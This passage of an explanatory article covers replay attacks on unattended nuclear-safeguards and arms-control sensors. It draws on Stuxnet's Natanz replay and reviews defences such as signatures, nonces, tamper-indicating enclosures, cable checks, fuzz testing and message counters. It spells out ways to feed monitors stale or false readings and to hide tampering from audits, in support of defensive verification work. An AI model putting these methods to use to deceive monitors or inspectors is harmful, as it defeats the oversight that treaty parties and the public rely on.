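# Replay attacks on unattended monitoring: feeding recorded normal readings to treaty sensors, and how to resist it

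## Stuxnet's replay at Natanz and the problem of unattended treaty sensors

A replay attack passes off genuine data from an earlier time as current. The term comes from computer security, where the simplest case is an intruder who records a valid login message and sends it again later. In monitoring, the attacker records sensor readings or camera images while a site runs normally, then shows the recording to whoever is watching while something else happens there. Because the recorded readings are real, they will usually pass a check for plausible values.

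Arms-control and non-proliferation treaties face this problem because much of their monitoring runs without people. An inspecting agency puts a camera or a radiation detector into a plant, seals it and leaves it to measure for weeks or months. The *host* is the party being checked, which owns and controls the site. The *inspector* is the party or agency that relies on the data to judge whether the host complies, and an *unattended sensor* is an instrument that runs on the host's site with no inspector present. A related attack uses *synthetic readings*, which are invented data made to look like normal readings. Examples include a constant typed into a program and the output of a model trained on months of real measurements.

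Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, carried out the best-known replay attack on an industrial plant. Analysts have studied its code in detail, and its method could also be used against treaty monitors, although Stuxnet itself did not attack one.

### Monitoring without inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. It calls these checks safeguards, and 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 field verifications at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. The average was a little over two per place, though sensitive sites get more, and instruments monitor sites between visits.

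For 2023, the IAEA reported 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, 165 facilities monitored by remote data transmission, 26,000 verified seals, and 1,056 non-destructive assay systems, which measure nuclear material without using up a sample. The assay total does not separate out the systems that run unattended. The IAEA article *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* reported around 160 unattended systems with 700 detectors and sensors in more than 40 countries, but it dates from about 2016 and the number has probably changed.

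The cameras take still pictures at fixed intervals, from one second in busy places to ten minutes or more in a storage hall. Stills use less battery power than film and are easier to review. Software picks out the frames with movement in them, and inspectors compare what they see with what the operator declared. Radiation detectors cover what cameras cannot see. At a CANDU reactor, a heavy-water design that is refueled several times a day, about 20 sensors track the fuel bundles from the core to the cooling pond. When the spent fuel is later moved to a store, a neutron detector attached to the cask can record for up to eight weeks on its own battery. At research reactors, another instrument calculates the reactor's power from the temperature and flow of the cooling water, since more power than the host declared could mean that the reactor has been making plutonium.

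In January 2016 the IAEA introduced one such instrument, the online enrichment monitor, at Natanz. A gamma-ray detector measures how much uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, is in the gas in a pipe. The monitor calculates the total amount of gas from pressure and temperature readings, then divides the uranium-235 by that total to get the enrichment level. A false pressure reading would therefore corrupt the result, as would a false gamma count. Sealed boxes and special tubing enclose the components, and a coat of paint shows any attempt to get in.

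With remote data transmission, staff at headquarters or in a regional office collect the data over a network, so inspectors don't have to travel to the plant for it. Staff can also notice early when a system is deteriorating, and keep some record of sites that inspectors cannot safely visit. The IAEA credits its field instruments and remote collection with preserving knowledge of nuclear material in Ukraine during the war. The draft safeguards approach for a mixed-oxide fuel plant under construction in Japan relies heavily on unattended systems.

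The agency puts the availability of its cameras, assay systems, unattended monitors and electronic seals above 99.9%. It defines availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses. This measures reliability, so a camera that delivered last month's pictures on time would count as available.

### How version 0.5 hid the valve attack

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed, and a plant links many centrifuges into a cascade. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes cascades at Natanz of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with the gas entering at stage 10. The centrifuges broke often, so each had three fast shut-off valves that let the plant isolate it while the others kept running. Each stage also had an exhaust valve to let gas out if the pressure rose too far. The centrifuges work near vacuum and are sensitive to pressure. Extra gas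 strains the rotors, and at about 100 millibar at room temperature the gas turns solid. Siemens industrial controllers, small computers that read sensors and operate valves, ran this protection system.

Stuxnet 0.5, the earliest version recovered, targeted those controllers. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed it for the security company Symantec in *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013). Someone had submitted a sample to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, and its command servers dated back to November 2005. It spread through infected project files for the Siemens engineering software. On the controller, the code sat between the electrical connections and the plant's own control program. According to Langner, it passed signals through in both directions while the attack was dormant, so the plant ran as before.

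Stuxnet then waited for steady operation, as defined by the conditions McDonald and colleagues list. The auxiliary valves, which control flow into and out of the stages and the cascade, had to hold their positions for 300 snapshots in a row. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297. Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had to have opened in the previous two days, and most of the pressure readings had to lie in an expected range. Meeting every condition could take about 30 days. The long wait made sense because a recording from a disturbed period would have repeatedly shown the disturbance on the screens.

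The recording consisted of 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs, taken one second apart. The code fed these back to the control program in a loop while closing valves in up to six cascades. It isolated every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages, half to four-fifths of those in most of the stages between, and none in the feed stage. In total, it isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, so the pressure rose.

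Meanwhile the plant's control program kept running. Langner explains that it was working from false inputs and that its commands no longer had any effect on the valves. The control-room screens also showed the replayed values, and any software alarm that depended on those readings would have received them too. If the attack code waited the full two hours and three minutes it allowed for the pressure to build, it would have played the same 21 seconds about 350 times.

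Version 0.5 of Stuxnet could already replay recorded readings or substitute synthetic defaults. McDonald and colleagues found that the code also stored the normal operating pressure at the start, then opened valves in one cascade to obtain a low reading that it could replay later. If it failed to get the normal pressure, it skipped that step and used default values written into the program. Langner suspects, though he is not certain, that the code also falsified the calibration of the separate small controllers that operated the exhaust valves, so that they would treat any pressure as normal and never open the valves. A defence that searched only for old data would have missed this, because the signal was live and was falsified only when it was converted into a pressure reading.

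In the last phases, the code opened most of the auxiliary valves, waited about three minutes, and then blocked every attempt to change a device for just under seven minutes, while still playing the false values. It then reset itself and began waiting again.

All of this is evidence only of what the attackers intended, and analysts disagree even about that. McDonald and colleagues note that the code waited for pressure to reach five times the normal level, enough to cause serious damage and perhaps to turn the gas solid inside the machines. Langner thinks the attackers tried to avoid a catastrophe, because wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have led Iranian engineers to look for the cause, while rotors that wore out early would have looked like the plant's usual trouble. The attack's actual effect on the plant is unknown. The Symantec analysts infer from the later change of strategy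 that version 0.5 did not fully meet its makers' goals. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that any trouble visible in the IAEA's reports for 2009 could have had another cause.

### The rotor-speed attack and a disputed replay

The versions of Stuxnet that made it famous in 2010 targeted a smaller Siemens controller, which set the speed of the centrifuges through frequency converters, the power supplies that drive the motors. Many accounts wrongly attribute the 21-second recording to this attack.

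Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) reconstructed the sequence in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, also written for Symantec. The code monitored the drives for about 13 days to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then set them to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it lowered them to 2 hertz and raised them again to 1,064 hertz, over 50 minutes. After that it alternated between the two routines. By Langner's figures, this meant raising the rotor speed from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600, and a month later lowering it to 120. On the way down and up again, each rotor passed through speeds at which it vibrates and can break.

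According to both analyses, Stuxnet suspended the plant's own control code during this attack. Langner argues that the suspension was enough to hide the attack. Monitoring software reads values from the controller's memory, not directly from the frequency converters, and the control program has to refresh those values. With the program halted, the memory kept the last speeds from before the attack, and a screen would have gone on showing them. Langner says flatly that this attack did not record and play back inputs, and that the method from version 0.5 would not have worked on the smaller controller.

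Falliere and colleagues had given a different account two years before, in which Stuxnet recorded the earlier operating frequencies and played them back to WinCC, the Siemens monitoring software, through functions it had hijacked in a Windows library. The two accounts may be partly about different machines, since Langner describes the controller and the dossier describes the Windows computer connected to it. They still conflict on whether the speed attack involved any playback, and the published analyses do not resolve this. It is also uncertain whether Natanz had a WinCC screen to display the false readings, because Langner could not find one in pictures of the control rooms.

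The confusion is understandable because the later versions still carried the valve attack, including its 21-second recording, so analysts found the recording routine and the speed attack in the same files. Falliere and colleagues found that a missing function kept the valve attack from ever running in those versions.

If Langner is right, the speed attack suggests that deceiving a monitoring system doesn't always require a recording. An operator would notice if pressure readings stopped fluctuating, but rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so repeating an old value is enough. Much of what treaty sensors monitor is also normally constant, such as a closed seal or a storage hall where nothing has moved for months.

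Stuxnet also hid its changes from anyone who inspected the controller's program. The hijacked library passed 93 of its 109 functions to the original library and intercepted the other 16, including those that read, write and list blocks of code. An engineer who asked for an infected block got a clean copy, and Stuxnet's own blocks did not appear in the list. An audit through the infected computer would have found nothing wrong. But Langner remarks that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down if anyone had taken off the protective headset.

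### When the host has the motive

At Natanz, an outsider deceived the plant's operators, who wanted to know how their machines were really running. Under a treaty, the operators or their state may instead be the ones deceiving an inspector, who may be in another country.

*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a briefing from Sandia National Laboratories and the IAEA, covers instruments that the agency shares with plant operators. It starts from the premise that, unless the agency's Director General instructs otherwise, the inspector must regard the partner as a potential adversary with a nation's resources. Operators find this frustrating and ask why the agency does not trust them. In many cases, the trust they want would let them alter the equipment or the data, and the agency's conclusions would then no longer be independent.

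The host has several advantages over Stuxnet's makers. It owns the building, the power supply and most of the cable runs, so it doesn't need to smuggle code in. Stuxnet had to wait up to a month for a quiet period and then recorded only 21 seconds of readings. A host can arrange a quiet period whenever it likes and record for a year, collecting normal readings for every season and for maintenance shutdowns. Tolk and Zendel advise treating any data that leave a protected housing unencrypted as data the host already has. By that reasoning, the host can add every unencrypted reading that passes along its cable to its stock of recordings.

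The inspector has advantages too. The operators at Natanz had ordinary industrial equipment, bought to run a process. An inspector can specify an instrument designed partly to resist deception, examine it before it is installed, and keep secrets in it that the host never learns. Unlike the makers of Stuxnet, who left no name, the host also risks being identified. A discovered replay is hard to explain as a fault, and the treaty partner will know whose site it happened on.

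A host also doesn't have to invent the technique. Langner argued in 2013 that Stuxnet was specific to one plant but its tactics were generic, and he expected every serious attacker to copy them.

### Signatures, nonces and challenges

Tolk and Zendel define *data authentication* as a cryptographic process that gives assurance that the data came from the designated sensor, that the sensor collected them in the right time window, and that nobody has changed them since. Replay attacks target the assurance about timing.

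The usual tool for the other two is a digital signature. The sensor holds a secret key, a long number that never leaves it, and uses the key to calculate a short string from each reading. The inspector has a matching key that can check these strings but cannot produce them. The check fails if anyone alters even one digit of the reading, and a counterfeit sensor without the secret key cannot produce a string that passes.

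However, a reading that the sensor signed in March still carries a valid signature in June. If the signed message does not show when the sensor made it, the host can store it and send it again. Encryption does not prevent this either, because the host can record and resend a message that it cannot read. The inspector also needs *freshness*, assurance that the sensor has just produced the data.

One way to check that a sensor's message is new is to use a *nonce*, an unpredictable number used only once. The inspector sends the nonce to the sensor, which adds it to its next message before signing. A recording made earlier cannot contain the number. This is the simplest form of *challenge-response*, a test in which the inspector sends an unpredictable request and checks whether the reply fits it. Other challenges change the sensor's physical surroundings. For instance, an inspector who can switch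 a lamp on and off at random moments can check for the flashes in the camera's pictures.

These measures would not have protected Natanz if the controller had signed its own reports to the control room. Stuxnet 0.5 gave its false values to the controller as inputs, so the controller would have signed the recording together with the nonce, and every check would have passed. A correct reply to a nonce proves that the device with the key is answering now, but not that its inputs show the present state of the plant.

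### Blocking, moving and the public record

A host can also interfere with monitors in cruder ways. It can cut a camera's power, cover its lens, take it down, or refuse to hand over its recordings, all of which leave a gap in the record. It can also turn the camera a few degrees or move the monitored equipment into the next room. The camera then sends current, correctly signed pictures of something that no longer matters, though a careful reviewer may notice that the view has changed. A good replay shows neither sign of tampering, because the record is complete and the view looks the same.

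Iran provides a documented case of blocking. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*, Tehran stopped observing an additional inspection protocol in February 2021, and from then on inspectors could not see what the cameras recorded. Iran said it would release the recordings if the parties restored the 2015 nuclear deal, and later called on the agency to dismantle the cameras. The agency knew it had lost its view of the sites, and governments could argue about the gap in public, which helped make it a bargaining chip.

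A successful replay produces no such argument, so the public record is biased towards failed deceptions and open refusals, and the number of known replays is a poor guide to how many there have been. Langner's team discovered Stuxnet's recording routine in 2010, in later versions that still contained it. By then, a scanning service had held a sample of version 0.5 for more than two years, and nobody had understood what it was. Langner estimated that version 0.5 might never have been recognised if the noisier later versions hadn't drawn attention to it.

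Tolk and Zendel apply the same reasoning to the IAEA. They write that people often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the agency's data or equipment. Without adequate measures to authenticate both and to reveal tampering, "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'". An inspector without such measures can neither accuse the host nor clear it, which hurts an honest host that accepted the sensors to prove its compliance.

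Adding authentication later does not fix this. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding it to a finished instrument has proved expensive and may be impossible, and they require data to be authenticated before an adversary can modify them. If a cable connects the detector to a separate signing computer, the host can access the readings before they are signed.

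## Closing the path from the sensor to the signed record

How much of the path from detector to signature needs protection depends on how capable the inspector expects the host to be. The IAEA designs and tests its instruments against a "National Level Threat", which Tolk and Zendel describe in detail. Such an adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can probably obtain a copy of the instrument to practise on, and it can make an exact counterfeit of any housing it damages. Its cryptographers can use a state's computers and may know of unpublished flaws in the operating system. It can also reach everything outside the sealed enclosures, including every cable.

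Two other abilities on the list are directly useful for replay. The adversary can pick up an instrument's electromagnetic emissions and learn when it is taking a triggered measurement, so it needs to play a recording only at those times. It can also build complex radiation sources, which it could use to imitate an earlier reading in front of the detector without touching the electronics. The agency authorises an instrument only after its own experts or an outside team have looked for ways the operator, backed by the host state, could defeat it (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008, *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*).

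### One reading, from the fuel pond to the reviewer's screen

In *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, Baldwin (2014) examined a family of instruments that US laboratories were developing to check spent reactor fuel before disposal. The fuel assembly, a bundle of used fuel rods, stands under water. A detector head surrounds it on three or four sides and picks up its radiation, typically for 100 seconds at a time. Cables carry the detector's electrical pulses to a box of electronics a few metres away, outside the pond. The box counts the pulses, turns the count into digital data, signs the data and passes them on. A host could insert a recording at any of the points below.

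| Point on the path | What a replay looks like there | What stops or reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene (the fuel and its surroundings) | The host presents an assembly that has already passed, or a radiation source that imitates one | Independent checks of the item's identity and position; unpredictable changes to the scene |
| Sensing element | A counterfeit detector head gives out the pulses of an earlier measurement | A tamper-indicating enclosure around the head; a test source that the inspector controls |
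| Analogue cable | A pulse generator sends recorded pulses up the cable | Tamper-indicating conduit; electrical checks of the cable; digitising beside the detector |
| Digitiser | Altered software replaces the current count with a stored one | An enclosure; inspection of hardware and code; tests with random settings |
| Signing unit | A host that has copied the secret key signs old readings with new dates | A key that never leaves the unit, and that the unit erases if someone opens it |
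| Storage or transmission | The host sends an old signed message again | A counter, time stamp or nonce inside each signed message |
| Review software | An altered program displays old data, or reports a failed signature check as passed | Clean software on the inspector's own computer |

A signature protects a reading only after the unit has signed it. Baldwin considers an inspector who seals the electronics box but leaves the detector head and cables exposed. The secret key might be safe, but nobody could tell whether the box was counting pulses from the detectors or from a remote-controlled pulse generator. "Digitally-signed garbage is still garbage," Baldwin writes, and a valid signature makes it worse because the inspector is more likely to believe the data. Stuxnet 0.5 exploited the same gap at Natanz.

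The data should be signed inside the same enclosure as the sensor. *Systems and methods for verification and authentication of remote sensing imagery*, a patent, describes an imaging sensor connected directly to the chip that signs its pictures. Once signed, the data can travel through places that the host controls, because the host can still delete or delay them but cannot alter them unnoticed. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation where signed data cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers.

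Some sensors make it hard to sign data at the source. A signing algorithm works on digital messages, but the information in a neutron detector's pulses is in their timing, so the pulses must first be converted, for instance into a list of arrival times. In Baldwin's example, the converter and the signing chip would have to sit under water next to spent fuel, where radiation damages electronics. Designers often have to leave a length of cable that carries unsigned signals, and the inspector has to protect it physically.

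Even an instrument with no gap between the sensor and the signed record can report misleading data. Some of the spent-fuel instruments place a neutron source beside the assembly and measure how much the fuel multiplies the neutrons. If the host swaps in a source of a different strength, the signed data are "bit-for-bit correct" but "utterly untrue" (Baldwin 2016, *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*). The earlier Baldwin report calls for four counts per assembly: the fuel alone, the fuel with the source, the source alone, and neither. The source-only count should expose a swap, provided the host does not change the source between counts.

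Haddal, DeLand and colleagues warn in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* that an attacker can also corrupt data while the inspectorate stores or analyses them, and can tamper with software on its way from the supplier. They advise checking every program against its hash, a short digital fingerprint, and getting the hash through a different channel from the program, because an attacker who controls the download page could otherwise replace both.

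### Enclosures and seals

A *tamper-indicating enclosure* is a continuous surface around the instrument that shows any attempt to get through it, though it does not keep the host out. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) explains that a seal on the lid reveals less, because an intruder can drill through the side instead.

Their survey describes several ways of making a surface hard to repair. Anodised aluminium has an oxide layer with a different texture from the metal underneath, so a cut shows. The IAEA powder-coats its equipment cabinets for a similar reason. Some seals have glass or ceramic bodies that shatter. Others contain scattered particles of hematite, an iron mineral, whose arrangement changes when someone cuts into the material. A random pattern of this kind also helps the inspector recognise the original box, which matters if the host can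 make an undamaged counterfeit.

All of these surfaces work only if someone looks at them. Inspectors need escorts, and sometimes scaffolding, to reach every side of a cabinet or conduit. Checking seals also takes labour. Nuclear Engineering International describes examiners touching and studying each one for anything odd in its appearance.

If the inspector finds the surface intact, Baldwin accepts the readings up to that day. If there is any evidence of a breach, Baldwin rejects everything since the last good inspection, even data with valid signatures, because the host may have had the signing key all that time. With one visit a year, a single suspicious mark could invalidate a year of data. Smartt and Gastelum point out that ordinary work in a plant scratches and breaks these surfaces, so the inspector will sometimes have to decide whether a mark is accidental damage or a sign of tampering.

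An enclosure can also detect tampering. If someone cuts into it, optical fibres in its walls stop carrying light, or a conductive fabric changes resistance. The instrument can keep its signing key in memory that needs constant power and erase the key when it detects an intrusion. The host then has only the signed messages it had already recorded and cannot produce new ones.

Researchers disagree about how far an inspector can rely on active detection. Tolk and colleagues thought in 2008 that, with enough layers of it, visual inspection might be needed only to resolve anomalies. Baldwin was more cautious in 2016, writing that most active methods cover only some of the ways in and that many attacks involve bypassing a switch. Smartt and Gastelum describe a further weakness of light and pressure sensors. An intruder may be able to restore the darkness or the pressure afterwards, so the sensor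 has to leave a record that nobody can erase. Baldwin's caution seems right when the adversary owns a copy of the instrument and can practise on it for months.

An attacker can use any opening in the enclosure. Mains power has to enter somewhere, and if the backup battery is outside, the host can cut the power whenever it chooses. A clock signal from outside can make old data look current unless its sender signs it, and so can a command to start or stop a measurement if the instrument accepts it from anyone. Baldwin also advises against guarding an instrument with cameras instead of an enclosure. A hole in an enclosure is still there when inspectors next visit, but a camera has to record the intrusion as it happens, and the camera itself needs protection. Baldwin knew of no IAEA-approved unattended instrument that relied on cameras for its security.

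The prototype spent-fuel instruments worked as detectors, but in 2016 none of them met any of Baldwin's requirements for unattended use, which include a secured instrument and signed data. Their detector heads and cables have large surfaces under water, where nobody can inspect them closely, and radiation could damage active tamper detection.

### Cables

Tolk and colleagues describe a plant where the designers ran long cables from the sensors to the digitisers without tamper-indicating conduit. Nobody noticed until the building was up, so workers had to add several hundred metres of conduit, in lengths short enough to pull a cable through, with sealed junction boxes between them. Inspectors then had to check the conduit and the seals on the boxes. The plant could have done without much of the conduit if the designers had put the digitisers closer to the sensors.

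Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Active Time-Domain Reflectometry for Unattended Safeguards Systems*, which covers work in 2016, calls conduit impractical over the distances between components, often 100 metres or more. The laboratory instead studied an electrical check in which an instrument sends a pulse down the cable and detects echoes. A splice or damaged section reflects part of the pulse, and the delay shows how far away it is. The check needs no visit, and the instrument can report the result remotely.

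Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi (2014), in *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data*, report that the IAEA began testing a commercial chip for the same purpose in 2013. The agency wanted it for analogue cameras, which cannot digitally sign their video at the source. It still needs such cameras in hot cells, the shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material, and in places where it shares a signal with the plant's own camera.

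Checks like these look for physical changes in the wiring, and they can miss microsecond pulses that someone couples into the cable from outside. A neutron counter's data consists of such pulses, so a host that had removed material could add the missing counts. Replaying a quiet period during a busy one would be harder, because the host would also have to suppress the real pulses, and that seems difficult without altering the cable.

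The IAEA has also looked at camera noise. Every image sensor leaves a faint pattern in its pictures that is unique to the device. In preliminary tests, Simlinger and colleagues got promising results with commercial forensic software on the agency's surveillance images. The pattern can show that a picture came from the right camera, but it is little use against a replay because last month's pictures from the same camera have the same pattern.

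### Instruments shared with the operator

Inspectors and operators share some measurement equipment because it is very expensive or sits deep inside an automated plant. Sharing can save money and reduce workers' exposure to radiation. However, *Data Authentication for the Nondestructive Assay of Spent Fuel* (Baldwin, 2015) notes that it also brings the other party, a new potential threat, inside the secure perimeter.

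In the simplest scheme for signing data, the same secret key creates and checks the authentication code, so an operator who could check a message could also forge one. Shared instruments therefore need separate keys for signing and checking, and ideally the instrument generates both itself. If several parties can also send the instrument commands, it has to verify who sent each one.

A host can benefit from seeing shared data even if it cannot alter them. Tolk and Zendel warn that an operator who sees the data knows when the equipment fails and can exploit the failure, which is especially serious with seals. If a motion sensor triggers a camera, an operator who can see the trigger signal can learn how much movement the sensor ignores, so the designer has to disguise that signal. The IAEA withholds measurement results until the operator has declared its material, because an operator who knew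 the measurement errors could adjust its declaration to fit them.

In return for sharing equipment with the IAEA, the operator agrees not to open it without the agency present, even to repair a fault, and that the agency must approve and install every software update. Shared equipment also needs a second vulnerability assessment, which covers the sharing arrangement.

Another approach, described by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, leaves the operator's instrument unchanged and adds a device that makes a cryptographically protected copy of its data for the inspectorate. Sandia and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, tested the device at the Springfields fuel plant in England. Protection starts where the data is copied, so the inspector can show what the operator's instrument reported but not that the report was true. Thomas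 and colleagues propose the device as a complement to inspector-owned equipment, useful for explaining anomalies, and it seems unsuited to a larger role.

### Testing an instrument with random settings

Enclosures and signatures help only if the instrument was free of tampering when the inspector sealed it. Malicious code already inside can replace readings before they reach the signing chip, with no further contact with the host. Haddal and colleagues find opportunities for tampering at nearly every stage of an instrument's life, including design, manufacture, customs and repair. A review before deployment can miss later changes.

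*Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for equipment that has been out of the inspector's hands. Before handing the instrument over, the inspector runs it through a secret sequence of random settings and records the output. When it comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the two outputs. Because the test exercises the software and hardware together, it can reveal an altered library or altered firmware that a check of the analysis program's own files would miss.

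They tried it on a sodium iodide detector, whose crystal gives off light when gamma rays strike it, connected to a small computer. A weak caesium-137 source stood in for the object under inspection. The attack code replaced functions in a widely used software library and left the measurement program untouched, much as Stuxnet had hijacked a library in the Siemens software.

In the first attack, the host knows that the inspector will measure a warhead between two and three o'clock on a Friday. During that hour, the code duplicates a random 10 per cent of the gamma-ray detections to hide the removal of 10 per cent of the warhead's material. The test used 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, randomly varying the detector's gain and pulse width and setting the computer's clock to random times between one and four. About a third of those times fell inside the attack window, where the code added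 counts although nobody had removed any material. The tampered instrument raised an alarm in 38 of the 100 measurements, while the clean one raised none.

The second attack monitors the total count and adds or drops detections to bring it close to an expected figure. Random gain and pulse width changed the true total, the code adjusted the count toward the expected figure, and the spectra no longer matched the baseline. This attack triggered 70 alarms in 100 measurements.

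Neither attack was a replay, but the test should catch a simple replay. Changing the gain stretches or squeezes the spectrum, so a program that always returned the same stored spectrum would be wrong at most settings. A host could defeat the test by recording spectra for many combinations of settings in advance, which is one reason to keep the sequence of settings secret and draw it from a wide range.

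The clean run in the second experiment also produced a false alarm. Its first measurement differed sharply from the baseline, perhaps because the detector had just started up. This was one error in 100, but under the experiment's rule a single alarm was enough to condemn the instrument, so an inspector following it would have accused an honest host. Vavrek and colleagues had also doubled the alarm threshold for this experiment, apparently because the detector's response had drifted more between the two runs.

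Temperature probably causes much of that drift, because it changes how strongly the detector amplifies the light from the crystal. The two runs took place in the same room within a few hours, but treaty inspection equipment might be away for weeks and come back in a different season. A threshold loose enough to allow for the resulting drift would let more tampering through. Vavrek and colleagues suggest detector materials that are less sensitive to their surroundings. They are also working on stabilising the gain, though they note that the extra machinery would give an attacker more to target.

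A more careful attacker could evade the test with code that analyses the gamma rays and acts only when it recognises weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Caesium would never trigger this code, so the inspector would need uranium and plutonium sources, which are harder to handle than a small caesium source. Some warhead-checking devices present another obstacle because their designers deliberately gave them few or no settings to prevent misuse.

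### Certification at Y-12

In the fuzz-testing scenario, the host has the instrument to itself for a legitimate reason. A state will not allow foreign electronics near its nuclear weapons until it is satisfied they are safe and do not collect or transmit secrets. Arms-control specialists call this check *certification*, and they call the inspector's corresponding task, making sure the equipment is genuine and works as intended, *authentication*. Sandia National Laboratories (2017) observes that one party generally has more confidence in the equipment at the start, and the other must gain that confidence before the equipment is used. The host therefore has to certify an instrument that the inspector supplies, and the inspector has to authenticate one that the host supplies.

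Under New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, the inspecting side had to send its equipment 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present. The host also stored it between uses. Vavrek and colleagues call certification a prime opportunity for tampering. New START allowed only simple neutron counters, which inspectors tested mainly by checking that they responded to a known source. A future treaty that measured warheads directly would need more complicated instruments, with more places to hide an alteration.

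Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States examined this conflict in the Data Authentication Demonstration of June 2022. It took place at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a working US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, as part of an imagined disarmament inspection. One of the three European countries supplied the equipment to the American host, and the partners studied how the host's certification procedures affected the inspector's confidence in the data.

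The equipment was the wired version of Sandia's Chain of Custody Item Monitor, an electronic seal with a loop of optical fibre. In the design described in *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019), the monitor signs all data at the source and numbers each message, and its enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering.

Those principles are hard to reconcile with an inspection by the host. If the monitor already holds its key, opening it to look for hidden transmitters erases the key, and the inspector has to set the monitor up again. If the inspector creates the key only after certification, the host has had access to an open instrument with no working tamper protection, and erasing the key later cannot reveal changes the host made before the key existed.

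Making several identical copies would ease the problem. The host could take some of them apart, and the inspector could choose at random which one to install and later dismantle spares the host had kept. Tampering with only a few copies would risk detection, and tampering with all of them would leave evidence in every spare. Vavrek and colleagues mention random selection and destructive testing as deterrents. They list the Y-12 demonstration among recent field trials but still consider authentication an open problem in arms control.

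### A neutron sensor without electronics

Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, try to remove the need to trust electronics. They argue that attackers can extract keys and that nobody can completely rule out hidden alterations in a chip. A sealed enclosure also prevents the host from checking what is inside. Their sensor is a small glass vessel of gel that both parties can examine.

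The gel contains droplets of superheated liquid, which is above its boiling point but has not yet boiled, at about 4,000 per cubic centimetre, and tens of millions of much smaller solid spheres. A neutron above a certain energy can make a droplet boil. The droplet, a tenth of a millimetre across, grows into a bubble about six times as wide and pushes nearby spheres out of place. Laser light passing through the gel scatters off all these particles into an intricate pattern that depends on their exact arrangement and on the beam's position and angle.

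Before the inspection, the inspector shines a laser into the vessel from many randomly chosen positions and angles and keeps a secret record of the resulting patterns. Afterwards, the inspector asks the host to repeat some of these measurements. If the new patterns match the record, the gel has not changed and no energetic neutron has left a bubble in it. The host can use its own laser and camera, because it cannot predict the right pattern without measuring the real sensor.

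To check a container for weapons material, the two parties put it between an array of these vessels and a source of neutrons with too little energy to form bubbles. Uranium-235 or plutonium-239 in the container would undergo fission and release faster neutrons, some of which would form bubbles. The result shows whether the container holds such material without revealing its amount or shape.

In the experiments, one to nine bubbles were enough to make a pattern statistically unrelated to the original in the three gels that scattered light most strongly. Philippe and d'Errico estimate that one vessel has about 25 million billion distinguishable combinations of position and angle. Recording them all at one per nanosecond would take about a year. They estimate that simulating one response would take an exascale supercomputer, which did not exist in 2020 but does now, three years per cubic centimetre.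 They knew of no machine-learning attack that had succeeded against optical devices of this type. These are estimates of how hard the known attacks would be, and Philippe and d'Errico call for government experts to try to break the sensor.

The sensor also provides much less information than most unattended monitors do. It shows whether at least one energetic neutron formed a bubble, but not when. In earlier tests of the gel without the solid spheres, the bubbles did not visibly change for two months, but a deployed instrument might have to stay in place for a year.

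The most reassuring result is also the easiest for a host to produce. A vessel kept away from the container throughout the inspection would return perfect patterns, because nothing had happened to it. Philippe and d'Errico address this by shuffling the vessels after the measurement and before the laser test, so that the host cannot put dummies in the array and produce the genuine vessels afterwards. That works while inspectors are present to take the vessels out of the array. If the vessels stayed on the host's site unattended, the inspector would need other proof that they had been next to the container the whole time.

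## Proving that data are fresh: timestamps, counters and nonces

The gel sensor gives its result only when inspectors come to read it, but most unattended sensors send or store signed readings all year. A signature does not expire, because the inspector's computer checks it using only the message, the signature itself and the sensor's public key, the half of the key pair that anyone may hold. If a neutron counter signs "412 counts per second" on 3 March, the message will pass the same check on 3 June, however many times the host sends it.

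In remote attestation, a device such as a phone or an AI chip proves to a distant computer what software it is running. *RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023), which covers this process, lists protection against replay separately from protection against alteration. A treaty sensor needs both protections, so its signed messages must contain something that ties them to a time. This can be a running count, a clock reading, a link to the previous message or a nonce, and a good design will use several of these.

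### Counters, clocks and chains

A counter needs the fewest resources of the three methods. The sensor numbers its messages and signs each number along with the reading. The inspector's computer stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message numbered at or below it. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, recommends this rule, together with an agreed policy for messages that arrive out of order.

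The rule stops a host from resending messages that the inspector already has, but not from holding back new ones and sending them later. Suppose the sensor sends one message a minute. On Monday the host falsely reports a power failure and stores the day's 1,440 messages. On Tuesday it cuts the sensor's power, carries out the activity it wants to hide, and sends Monday's messages at the usual rate. On Wednesday it restores the power. The inspector receives nothing on Monday, then messages with valid signatures and no gap in their numbering.

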